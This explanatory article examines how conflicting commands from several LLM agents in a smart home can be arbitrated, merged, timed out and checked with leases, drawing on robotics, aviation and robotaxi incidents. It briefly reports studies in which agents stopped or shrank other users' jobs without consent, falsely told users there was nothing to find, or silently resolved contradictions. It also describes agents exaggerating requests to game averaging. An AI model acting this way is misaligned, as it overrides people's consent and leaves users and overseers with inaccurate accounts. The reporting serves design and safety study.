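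If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the system abstains, keeping the existing claim active and storing the new one as a pending alternative. Suppose a resident said 24 hours ago that the house would be empty, and a motion sensor now indicates that somebody is home. With neutral trust and fully relevant evidence, the resident's claim scores (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67 and the sensor's scores (1 + 0.85 + 0.5)/3 = 0.78, so the sensor's claim wins. If the resident had spoken only 12 hours ago, the resident's claim would score 0.74, and the system would abstain.

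Jlassi and colleagues compared their system with a rule that keeps the most recent claim. A wrong overwrite is a case where the correct claim was available but the system chose another.

| Test | Rule | Cases decided | Correct when decided | Wrong overwrites when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,950 rumour cases | Latest claim | 100% | 16.0% | not measurable |
| | Score | 73.7% | 17.7% | not measurable |
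| 495 questions | Latest claim | 89.5% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| | Score | 20.6% | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| 3,456 synthetic cases | Latest claim | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |
| | Score | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |

The score reduced wrong overwrites in both tests that could measure them, but the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only on the synthetic cases. If abstentions count as errors, however, using the score gave the right answer in 39.9% of the synthetic cases, compared with 56.8% for choosing the latest claim.

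The question test held trust at 0.5 for every source, so it can't show whether past performance helps. Trust scores did help in the synthetic test, where fixing them at 0.5 reduced the share of cases decided from 57.7% to 32.6%, and accuracy on decided cases from 69.2% to 63.2%. But the sources in that test were designed to differ in reliability. On the real rumours, choosing by trust alone was right in 15.5% of cases, slightly less often than choosing the latest claim.

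Abstention suits a memory better than a device, because a database can hold two conflicting claims until somebody checks them, while a fan has to run at some speed. The system also moves an agent's trust halfway to the neutral value of 0.5 every 30 days. An agent at 0.9 with no new checked outcomes would fall to 0.6 after 60 days. Fires are rare, so an agent that deals only with them would nearly always be close to neutral.

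The system also sometimes depended on arrival order. When the researchers submitted claims one at a time in the same order, the final state was always the same. When they submitted them concurrently, one workload reproduced that state in 30% of runs and two never did. No claims were lost, but the claim chosen as active varied. This affects only labels in a memory, but in a door lock it would determine whether the door opened.

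### When a record should count

Past performance is relevant when two agents are answering the same question and someone can later check the answer. If two agents disagree about whether the bedroom will reach 19 °C by morning, the one with more accurate past forecasts deserves more trust. The Health and Energy agents, however, may agree about what each fan speed will do and still disagree about whether cleaner air is worth the electricity. Past accuracy can't resolve that disagreement, because the answer depends on what the residents want.

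Whether to rely on an agent depends on the stakes as well as its record. Jøsang distinguishes how reliable something is from whether to depend on it. Someone may refuse to climb down an old rope in a fire drill but use the same rope in a real fire, because staying would be worse. Similarly, an agent that is right 95% of the time may be reliable enough to control the fan, but not to unlock the front door at night without other evidence.

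The system can also take control away from an agent because of its poor record, without deciding which of its rivals is right. If the Health agent's air-quality predictions keep failing, the system could stop giving it leases for the fan and ask a resident to check the sensor.

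## Merging commands instead of choosing a winner

Fixed rankings, LLM arbiters and record scores all let one agent's command through and discard the rest. This wastes information, because each agent sends only its preferred command and not the others it could accept. Kaminka's lecture notes, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, give the example of a robot choosing a direction of travel. A program that avoids obstacles can accept any heading from 20° to 160° and sends its preferred one, 90°. A program that steers towards the goal can accept −30° to 30° and sends 0°. Whichever program ranks higher, the robot takes a heading that the other can't accept, although any heading from 20° to 30° would suit both.

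Averaging the two preferred angles doesn't help here, because the result, 45°, is outside the goal-seeking program's range. To find where the two ranges overlap, the system needs more information than each program's preferred angle. The main ways of merging commands differ in how much information the agents must provide.

| Method | What each agent sends | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | One command | The mean of the commands, often weighted |
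| Voting | A score for every possible action | The action with the highest total |
| Shared limits | The range it can accept | Something inside every range |
| Negotiation | A series of offers | Whatever the agents agree on |

### Averaging

If agent *i* requests *u*<sub>*i*</sub> and has weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, the merged command is

*u* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

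For the fan in the example house, Health's 80%, Climate's 50% and Energy's 20% average to 50% with equal weights. Weighting them by the agents' priorities (0.9, 0.5 and 0.6) gives 54.5%. Averaging suits the fan because any speed between two acceptable ones is usually acceptable too. It also lets Climate, which might never control the fan under a fixed ranking, influence the speed in every cycle.

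However, averaging lets an agent gain by exaggerating its request. If Energy asks for 0% instead of 20%, the fan slows from 50% to 43%. Health can respond by asking for 100%, which brings the fan back to 50%, but the requests no longer show what either agent needs. The median is harder to manipulate because it stays at 50% however far Energy's request falls below that. But using the median again means following a single agent's command, here Climate's.

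An average can also suit nobody. If the air clears only when a fan runs above 60% and the residents can't sleep when it runs above 30%, running it at 50% leaves the air stale and keeps them awake. It would be better to run it at 80% until bedtime and at 20% afterwards. Kaminka warns that a compromise may not be good enough for anyone, and that a system sometimes has to choose between commands.

The front door always requires a choice, because "lock" and "unlock" have no average. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes the same problem for a robot that receives the commands "up" and "right", and solves it by blending probabilities instead of commands. With equal weights, the door would unlock with a probability of 0.5. That is well defined, but it would leave a 50% chance of the door staying locked during a fire.

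Steering looks more like the fan, since a robot can turn by any angle, but averaging can make it crash. Suppose a box stands straight ahead. One agent would pass it on the left and steers 20° left, while the other steers 20° right. Each command is safe, but their average sends the robot straight into the box. Unequal weights help only if they are very unequal. If the robot needs to turn at least 15° to clear the box and the left-turning agent has a share *w* of the weight, the robot passes on the left only if

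20*w* − 20(1 − *w*) ≥ 15, so *w* ≥ 0.875.

Averaging is safe when the set of safe commands is *convex*, meaning that any command between two safe ones is also safe. The box splits the safe steering angles into two groups, so they don't form a convex set. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) analyses machines that a person and a program steer together, such as powered wheelchairs, and shows that averaging is a special case of a more general method. Averaging requires assuming that each side has a single best option and that other options get steadily worse the further they are from it. The general method keeps several options open for each side and looks for the combination that is best for both.

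*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm steered jointly by a person and a program. Their commands were averaged, and a safety filter corrected the result before the arm moved. In simulations and in a virtual-reality test with ten people, the filter reduced the time the arm spent violating its safety margin. Filtering the commands before averaging them wouldn't have worked, because two safe commands could still combine into an unsafe one. Even a filter applied afterward might only stop the robot in front of an obstacle, since a small correction to the left is no better than one to the right.

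Their system also gives the program less weight the further its command is from the person's. At the box, the person would have nearly full control, and the robot would pass on the side the person chose. This works because the person is the natural choice to take over. Two software agents that disagree would still need a rule for which one gets more weight.

### Voting on actions

A robot architecture called DAMN (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation) has its programs vote on actions. As Rosenblatt (1997) explains in *DAMN*, this takes several goals into account "without the need to average commands". Carnegie Mellon University used it on its Navlab self-driving vehicles in the 1990s. Each program, such as one that follows the road or avoids obstacles, gives every possible steering command a vote *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) between −1 and +1. The arbiter then picks the action *a* with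 the highest weighted total,

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*), where the weights add up to 1.

The following votes are invented for the robot and the box, with a weight of 0.5 for each agent.

| Steering | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Soft left | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Straight ahead | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| Soft right | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
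| Hard right | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The robot passes on the left. The agents still disagree about which side is better, but their votes show that both consider straight ahead the worst option, which their favourite commands alone would not reveal.

DAMN can also steer between the listed options. It smooths the votes, fits a parabola through the winner and its two neighbours, and steers towards the parabola's peak. Without the smoothing, the peak in this example is a quarter of a step from soft left towards hard left, which takes the robot a little further from the box.

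The totals for left and right are close, so a small change in the votes could make the robot switch sides. If it kept switching, it might hit the box. DAMN therefore includes a program that votes against reversing the current turn.

A weighted total can also override a warning. If the obstacle-avoiding program has a weight of 0.25 and votes −1, and the goal-seeking program has a weight of 0.75 and votes +1, driving into the obstacle scores +0.5. The vehicles avoided obstacles when obstacle avoidance had a weight of either 0.75 or 0.9, which suggests the exact weight doesn't matter much, but both settings strongly favour safety. In Kaminka's version, a program can veto an action by voting minus infinity. His notes also suggest changing the weights with the situation, for instance doubling the weight of obstacle avoidance when an obstacle is near.

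Settings that depend on each other need to be decided together. If one agent proposes a sharp turn at walking pace and another proposes driving straight ahead at high speed, separate votes on steering and speed could produce a sharp turn at high speed, which might tip the vehicle over. DAMN used separate arbiters for steering and speed, but many of the programs voting on speed took the chosen turn into account.

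In the house, each LLM agent could score five fan speeds in the same call that now produces a single speed. Voting adds much less at the front door, because if Safety and Security both vote at full strength for opposite positions, the one with the larger weight wins, just as it would under a fixed ranking.

### Limits that every agent accepts

For speed, DAMN uses a simpler method. Each program states the highest speed it can accept, and the vehicle drives at the lowest of these. More generally, if agent *i* accepts anything from *l*<sub>*i*</sub> to *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, the device may use any value *u* with

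max *l*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *u* ≤ min *h*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose Health accepts any fan speed of at least 40%, Climate accepts 30% to 70%, and Energy accepts at most 60%. Any speed from 40% to 60% satisfies all three, so a second rule has to pick one. A rule that minimizes energy use would pick 40%. A safety filter also keeps commands within limits, but it takes those limits from a model of what is dangerous rather than from the ranges the agents accept.

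If Energy's maximum were 30%, no speed would satisfy every agent, and the system would need another method to choose one. An agent can also get its way by stating a narrower range than it needs. Health could claim it can't accept less than 60%, which would force the fan to 60%. The system can make this harder by using measurements to calculate the limits, such as the lowest speed that keeps carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million.

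### Negotiating over batteries and generators

Negotiation lets an agent concede what matters little to it in return for what matters more. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, tests this on a simulated power grid with two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar plants. A cost agent tries to supply electricity cheaply, while a resilience agent tries to save diesel and keep the batteries charged for emergencies. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and neither has to reveal its objective to the other.

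The test used one evening hour in which the agents' commands conflicted for everything except the solar plants. The cost agent requested 600 kilowatts from the generators and 337.5 kilowatts from the batteries. The resilience agent called for the generators to be off and the batteries to charge at 337.5 kilowatts.

The researchers compared three modes:

- In *bilateral negotiation*, the agents exchange offers directly.
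- With a *structured mediator*, a third LLM agent collects the offers, proposes compromises and gives more weight to agents that cooperate.
- In *procedural deconfliction*, an ordinary program calculates the compromises with a fixed formula.

In round *k*, the program calculates a weighted average of the offers, called the centroid:

*c*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub>.

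Here *x*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> is agent *i*'s offer, a list of settings for all the devices. All weights start at 1. After that, an agent's weight is

*w*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> = distance(*x*<sub>*i*,0</sub>, *c*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) / distance(*x*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub>, *c*<sub>*k*−1</sub>).

An agent that halves its distance to the previous centroid doubles its weight. If an agent accepts the centroid exactly, its weight becomes infinite and the negotiation ends.

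The cost agent's second offer comes from a sample exchange in the paper. The last row of the table shows what the formula would produce if the resilience agent didn't change its offer.

| | Generators (kW) | Battery discharge (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent, first request | 600 | 337.5 |
| Resilience agent, first request | 0 | −337.5 |
| First centroid | 300 | 0 |
| Cost agent, second offer | 336 | 315 |
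| Next centroid | 198 | 46 |

The cost agent gave up a lot of diesel and very little battery power. Its weight rises to 1.43, so the centroid moves towards its position on the batteries. The resilience agent also benefits, because it aims to minimise the combined output of generators and batteries, which falls from 300 to 244 kilowatts.

This kind of trade needs more than one quantity. If only Health and Energy were negotiating over the fan, starting at 80% and 20%, the first centroid would be 50%. If Energy then moved to 40%, its weight would be 30/10 = 3, and the next centroid would be (3 × 40 + 80)/4 = 50%. The extra weight cancels the concession, so the result stays at 50% however the two agents move towards it.

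The researchers ran 20 trials of each mode and plotted one randomly chosen trial per mode. In these examples, direct negotiation reached agreement in five rounds, with the generators off and the batteries supplying 235 kilowatts. The mediator needed nine rounds. The procedural mode reached no agreement in ten, the maximum allowed. The resilience agent had lowered its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02 and would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. The program then imposed its last centroid, so an agent can end up with a result it never accepted. The cost agent's sample instructions included a warning that it would "not be considered in the future" if there was no agreement after ten rounds, but the procedural mode does not do this.

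Each agent's success score is its average result over the 20 trials, where 1 is the best it could achieve and 0 the worst.

| Mode | Cost agent | Resilience agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Structured mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Procedural | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
| First centroid, no negotiation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three modes gave both agents a better result than splitting the difference. Poudel and colleagues compared the outcomes with the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. Direct negotiation reached this front across the trials, but its results varied the most and were the least evenly shared. The more structured modes gave fairer and more consistent results but were less efficient.

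The averages only partly support that pattern. The gap between the two agents' scores is 0.07 for both bilateral negotiation and the procedural mode, and 0.12 for the mediator. Bilateral negotiation may look fair on average because it favoured different agents in different trials. The procedural mode, the most structured of the three, also has a higher combined score than the mediator (1.19 compared with 1.14). All the trials used the same hour of the same simulated grid, so they show how much the language model's answers vary but not how the modes would compare in other situations.

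The researchers calculated the Pareto front with ordinary optimisation software, using both agents' objectives. A household that knows all its agents' objectives could do the same and skip the negotiation. Negotiation makes more sense when different companies own the agents and want to keep their objectives private. It is also slow, since ten rounds would take at least 10 to 50 seconds at one to five seconds per LLM call, as in HearthNet. That is fast enough for planning a power grid's next hour, but it could be too slow for the fan's 20-second cycle.

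### Two pilots and one aircraft

Some Airbus aircraft merge commands by adding them. Each pilot has a sidestick, and the two sticks aren't mechanically connected, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The airline manual quoted in ATSB's *Control issues during landing and go-around involving Airbus A321, VH-OYF* (2026), an Australian investigation report, explains that the aircraft adds the two inputs and limits the total to one stick's full deflection. If 1 stands for full deflection in one direction and −1 for the other, the combined command is

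*u* = max(−1, min(1, *u*₁ + *u*₂)).

When one pilot's stick is at rest, adding the two commands leaves the other pilot's command unchanged, while averaging would cut it in half. Normally only one pilot should be flying. If both move their sticks, lights come on and a voice announces "dual input". Either pilot can press a button to switch off the other's stick, and the aircraft announces who has priority.

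On 16 August 2018, an Airbus A320 operated by the German airline Condor nearly hit a helicopter after taking off from Kavala in Greece. The Greek investigators' report, AAIASB's *Serious incident of Aircraft D-AICD in the Airspace of Kavala Airport* (2021), describes how the pilots gave the aircraft opposing commands. The first officer was flying and had slowed the climb when the collision-avoidance system TCAS warned of traffic. TCAS first ordered the crew to maintain vertical speed, then to descend instead. The captain pushed the nose down without announcing a takeover. The first officer, unaware of this, felt the aircraft respond strangely and pulled the nose up.

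After TCAS ordered a faster descent, the captain's input averaged 2.95° nose down and the first officer's 2.14° nose up. The sum was 0.81° nose down, so the first officer cancelled almost three-quarters of the captain's command. For 22 seconds it was unclear who was flying. The aircraft passed 208 feet below the helicopter and 167 metres to the side. It was then descending towards high ground, and a terrain warning sounded before the captain took control and climbed.

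Neither pilot remembered noticing the dual-input alert. The merging rule was only part of the problem. According to AeroInside's *Condor A320 at Kavala on Aug 16th 2018*, the English version of the report lists three root causes: air traffic control hadn't told the crew about the helicopter, the first officer responded wrongly to the first TCAS warnings, and the captain intervened without taking over.

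In June 2025, the captain of a Jetstar A321 landing in Sydney ordered the first officer to abandon the landing and then instinctively moved the other stick. Both pilots were commanding the aircraft for six seconds. The captain heard the alert, pressed the priority button and took over, and the ATSB found no harmful effect on the aircraft's performance. Dual inputs also happen on aircraft with connected controls. *Dual inputs an underestimated phenomenon on aeroplanes with conventional flight controls*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes serious cases on other aircraft and warns that a pilot surprised by the aircraft's behaviour may try to counter a colleague's input.

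Software agents could fall into the same pattern if they sent changes instead of setpoints. Suppose Health asks the fan to run 10 points faster and Energy asks it to run 10 points slower. The speed doesn't change, so each agent concludes that its command was too weak and sends a bigger one. Telling each agent what the other requested would prevent this. A lease, like the priority button, would leave one agent in control.

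### One agent for everyone

The system could also merge the agents into one that receives all the goals and sends one command. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a *coordinator* with teams in which each user has a separate agent, using 77 scenarios, up to five language models and usually 20 runs per scenario. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They could never all get everything they asked for, but reasonable compromises were possible.

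The table gives results for two of the models when team members could message each other.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both rebooked in time | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

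In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved 7% and 2% of the best possible value. In the clinic, however, where agents could also share information through patients' notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent four to seven times per run. In group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in its context before acting in only 47% to 67% of runs.

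Paliskara and colleagues tested a simple remedy for that last failure. They repeated failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read all its messages, and the agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of runs. The figure was 45.5% when the runs were repeated unchanged and 47.4% when only a lead agent could place the order. A home could use the same rule for any device that can safely wait, refusing an agent's command until that agent has read the other agents' latest messages.

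Teams could sometimes beat the coordinator. In the clinic, extra instructions, such as not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, though the coordinator didn't have those instructions. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent whose instructions included ranking jobs by value took teams past the coordinator for four and eight users, but not for sixteen. The coordinator's advantage therefore seems to come partly from making one agent responsible for the whole result, which a team can also do.

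None of these tests involved physical devices. In the example house, a single agent for health, climate and energy would send the fan one speed instead of three, but it would still have to decide how much electricity cleaner air is worth. No other agent would be there to challenge a bad decision, which is a reason to keep at least the fire response separate.

*MALLM* (2025), from Stony Brook University, tested the opposite design in a real setting for 30 days. Each of four users had a personal LLM agent running on a local device. The agents combined sensor data with what they had learned about their users, argued from the evidence and tried to reach a consensus. User satisfaction was 87.3%, compared with 62.5% for majority voting. With only four users, one person going from completely dissatisfied to completely satisfied would account for the whole difference. Majority voting is also a weak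 baseline for a group of four, since it can tie and doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels. The comparison didn't include a coordinator, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a single agent often does better than a team.

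## Timeouts, stale commands and fallbacks

An arbiter may choose no command, choose one too late or choose the wrong one. A *fallback* is what the system does when its preferred way of deciding fails or runs out of time. It can replace an arbiter that has stopped responding, but a wrong command still reaches the device unless something detects the mistake.

### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose a language model arbitrates 1,000 conflicts in a house and gives 20 unreadable answers and 50 that are readable but wrong. S5-SHB Agent would pass only the 20 unreadable cases to its next layer, the record score. If the score settles 16 of them correctly, 4 + 50 = 54 errors remain, and 50 would remain even if it settled all 20 correctly.

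Better detection of wrong answers helps more than a better fallback. Suppose an acceptance test rejects 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 19 of the 930 right ones. The next layer then handles 69 conflicts. If it still gets 80% right, it makes about 14 errors, and the 20 wrong answers that passed the test bring the total to 34. A stricter test that rejected 120 right answers instead of 19 could erase this gain, bringing the total back to 54.

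Errors can also enter before the arbiter runs, when an agent requests data. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) studied requests that a server accepts but doesn't interpret correctly. For example, an agent might ask the home's software which windows are "ajar" when the software only uses the word "open". The software may then return an empty list and a success code, just as it would if every window were closed. Across twelve language models, the agents noticed such failures in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41%, they wrongly told the user there was nothing to find. Listing the permitted words in a form that software can check cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

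Withholding suspect data prevents far more wrong answers than attaching a warning to it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), unprotected agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases, and warnings barely changed that. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect value, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. The agents were right no more often, but they gave no answer instead of a wrong one, and a fallback can act on a missing answer.

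Some agents don't report conflicts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sorted 25 failures of LLM agents by type, and in two of them Gemini 3 Flash resolved a contradiction without mentioning it. If an agent does this while controlling devices in a house, it acts as its own arbiter, and no later layer of conflict handling will run.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of failures in an LLM agent system in regular use. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from happening again. The best detector was a person reading the output. In the example house, the person who notices the fault might be a resident who wakes up in a stuffy bedroom after the fan has run too slowly for hours.

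### Causes that defeat every layer

Adding layers gives much less protection if one cause can make them all fail. Suppose two layers each choose wrongly in 1 of 100 conflicts. If they fail independently, both are wrong in 1 of 10,000 conflicts. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each layer's errors, both are wrong in about 11.

A faulty sensor can mislead every agent that relies on it. If the carbon dioxide sensor sticks at 500 parts per million, Health will classify the air as fresh and request a fan speed of 20%, just as Energy does. Because their commands match, the cascade has no conflict to resolve, however many layers it has. A simple check for readings that don't change would catch this, because carbon dioxide should rise overnight in a closed bedroom with people in it.

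Clock, network and power failures can also affect several layers at once. If a power cut stops the arbiter and all its fallbacks, the devices need built-in behaviour that doesn't depend on them.

### What a device does while it waits

Until a decision arrives, the device has to do something.

| While waiting, the device | Works for | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its last command | A fan at a moderate speed | Conditions have changed, as when a cart is rolling towards a wall |
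| Goes to a safe state | A cart in an empty warehouse | The state is safe only in some places or situations |
| Obeys the highest-ranked agent | Short delays over a fan or lamp | That agent is wrong and its command is hard to undo |

All three fallbacks can fail when the device is a front-door lock. If the last command was to lock the door for the night, keeping that command would leave it locked during a fire. If "unlocked" were the safe state, a burglar could open the door by jamming the network until the arbiter timed out. Obeying the highest-ranked agent has the same weaknesses as a fixed ranking.

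The timeout must leave the fallback enough time to act. If harm occurs after *D* seconds and the fallback needs *R* seconds to work, the arbiter can wait at most *D* − *R* seconds. For example, if a leaking washing machine will flood the hall in 60 seconds and the water valve takes 15 seconds to close, the fallback must start closing the valve within 45 seconds. A much shorter timeout would be safer in a flood but would discard useful replies. If model calls take one to five seconds, a three-second limit could cut off many of them.

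A reply may also arrive after the timeout. If the fallback sets the fan to 80% after three seconds and the arbiter replies with 20% a second later, the fan could change speed again unnecessarily. The program can number its decisions and ignore replies to any it has already closed.

### When pulling over was the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the taxi stopped, then began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

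According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between leaving traffic and staying put after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It classified this impact as a side collision, so it chose pulling over as the fallback.

The car also had five levels of fallback for malfunctions, from finishing the day's work before maintenance to stopping at once in the lane, according to an engineering report released by Cruise (2024). Each level begins when the car detects a failure in itself. Before the crash the car had detected none, and the investigators found no hardware or software failure. The decision to pull over came from a system that appeared to be working, as did the 50 readable but wrong answers.

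One of these fallbacks did limit the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the car detected that it wasn't moving properly and slowed to a stop. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the target state of such a fallback a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that the term doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. A car is usually safer at the kerb than in traffic, but driving there is dangerous if someone is under the car. Cruise's remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and suggests that public anger about stalled robotaxis may have led the designers to favour clearing the road quickly. Cruise responded with a software update that would have kept the car where it was.

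### When waiting for help was the wrong fallback

Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator in a filing that a car waits until somebody answers, which usually happens quickly.

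From about 5 p.m., the requests arrived faster than the staff could handle them, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of them were at dark signals, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

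A small excess of requests can cause long waits. If 20 workers each answer one request a minute and 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next request will take 15 minutes to reach a worker. Asking a person is a good fallback when one car needs help, but the power cut left many cars needing help from the same group of people at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

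A stopped car can block emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled Waymo blocked its way, and a fire crew that had to move another car. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city says its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut at the time.

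Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, notes that staff might need to release particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car independently. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send them less often. These changes address power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks, KQED reports.

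After a collision, a car should stay still until somebody has checked around and under it. But at a dark junction, it needs a second fallback for when nobody answers, such as crossing slowly when the way is clear or turning off the main road to park.

### Switching back and forth

A fallback can also start and stop too often. A single timed-out call can make the fan jump from the 20% set by the arbiter to the 80% set by the fixed ranking and back. If 5% of calls time out, this happens about nine times an hour.

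The system could instead keep the last speed through isolated timeouts and use the ranking only after three in a row. If timeouts are independent, three in a row happen by chance about once every two days. However, the system would take a minute to respond to a real outage instead of 20 seconds. It could also require ten successful calls before giving control back to the arbiter.

Using separate conditions for entering and leaving a mode, called *hysteresis*, also helps with sensor readings. The next table compares a fan that runs at 80% whenever carbon dioxide is at least 1,000 parts per million with one that switches to 80% at 1,000 and returns to 20% only below 800.

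| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,010 | 80% | 80% |
| 990 | 20% | 80% |
| 1,005 | 80% | 80% |
| 940 | 20% | 80% |
| 790 | 20% | 20% |

The first fan changes speed four times and the second only twice. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the sensor's normal fluctuations, but if it is too large, the fan may never slow down. In a crowded room, for instance, the reading might never fall below 800.

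A *minimum hold time*, like the compressor delay in BACnet's slot 6, limits switching directly. If the fan must keep each speed for ten minutes, it can change at most six times an hour, however much the readings change. Hold times shouldn't delay a response to danger, so the fan should stop when smoke is detected, even if it changed speed a minute ago. For the same reason, a system can enter a protective mode immediately and leave it slowly.

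Rangila and colleagues report that, in sessions with two of the Gemini models, the difficulty of adding a block to S5-SHB Agent's blockchain kept switching between two levels. The switching was harmless because it only changed how long the system took to add a block.

### How HearthNet rejects stale commands

A *stale* command was reasonable when an agent issued it but no longer fits the situation when it arrives. Suppose Security sends "lock" at 02:00:00 and the network delays the message. At 02:00:05, the Emergency Scanner detects smoke and unlocks the front door. The old command arrives at 02:00:10 and locks the door again. A five-second expiry time would prevent this, but a 30-second one would not.

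HearthNet uses expiry times and also checks whether the home has changed since the agent made its decision. A *librarian* agent records the home's state and every important event in Git, a tool that programmers use to track versions of files. Each saved version, or *commit*, has its own identifier. Zhan and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The agent that receives a request loads the latest recorded state, the policy on which agents may do what, and the identifier of the latest commit.
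2. The root agent divides the request into tasks, and the agents that manage devices propose specific actions.
3. The root agent checks that each proposal rests on the current recorded state, fits what the residents currently want and follows the policy. If it does, the root agent issues a lease.
4. The managing agent sends the command and the lease to the *device adapter*, a simple program that operates the device. The adapter verifies the lease, and the librarian records the result.

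A lease might allow one agent to set the bedroom fan between 30% and 60% until 22:05. It also contains the commits that the decision and the policy are based on, and a written reason for later audits. The adapter rejects a command if its lease is missing, expired, based on an outdated commit or meant for something else. The adapter is ordinary code, so an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. In the fire example, if the scanner's action reaches the record, unlocking the door would create a new commit, and the adapter would reject the old "lock" command.

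To test this, the researchers restarted an agent, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicts detected and resolved | 5 of 5 |
| Stale commands rejected | 5 of 5 |
| Expired or invalid leases rejected | 5 of 5 |
| Valid commands wrongly rejected | 0 |
| Requests involving several devices completed | 4 of 5 |

Checking a lease took less than 0.01 milliseconds in 95% of cases, while each model call took one to five seconds, so leaving out the check would save almost no time. The one incomplete request failed because the agent on the phone mistook one app icon for another. A lease can't prevent that kind of error, because the agent had permission to act.

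The check must also ignore irrelevant changes. Suppose the record changes at random, once every 10 seconds on average, and an agent takes 5 seconds to decide. If any change made a command stale, the system would reject 39% of commands, often because of irrelevant changes such as a lamp being switched on in another room. Zhan and colleagues write that the root agent looks for changes in the relevant state, but don't define which changes are relevant. A command based on the latest record can still be wrong if the record itself is wrong. If somebody turns the bolt by hand and no sensor detects it, every agent will work from the same outdated position.

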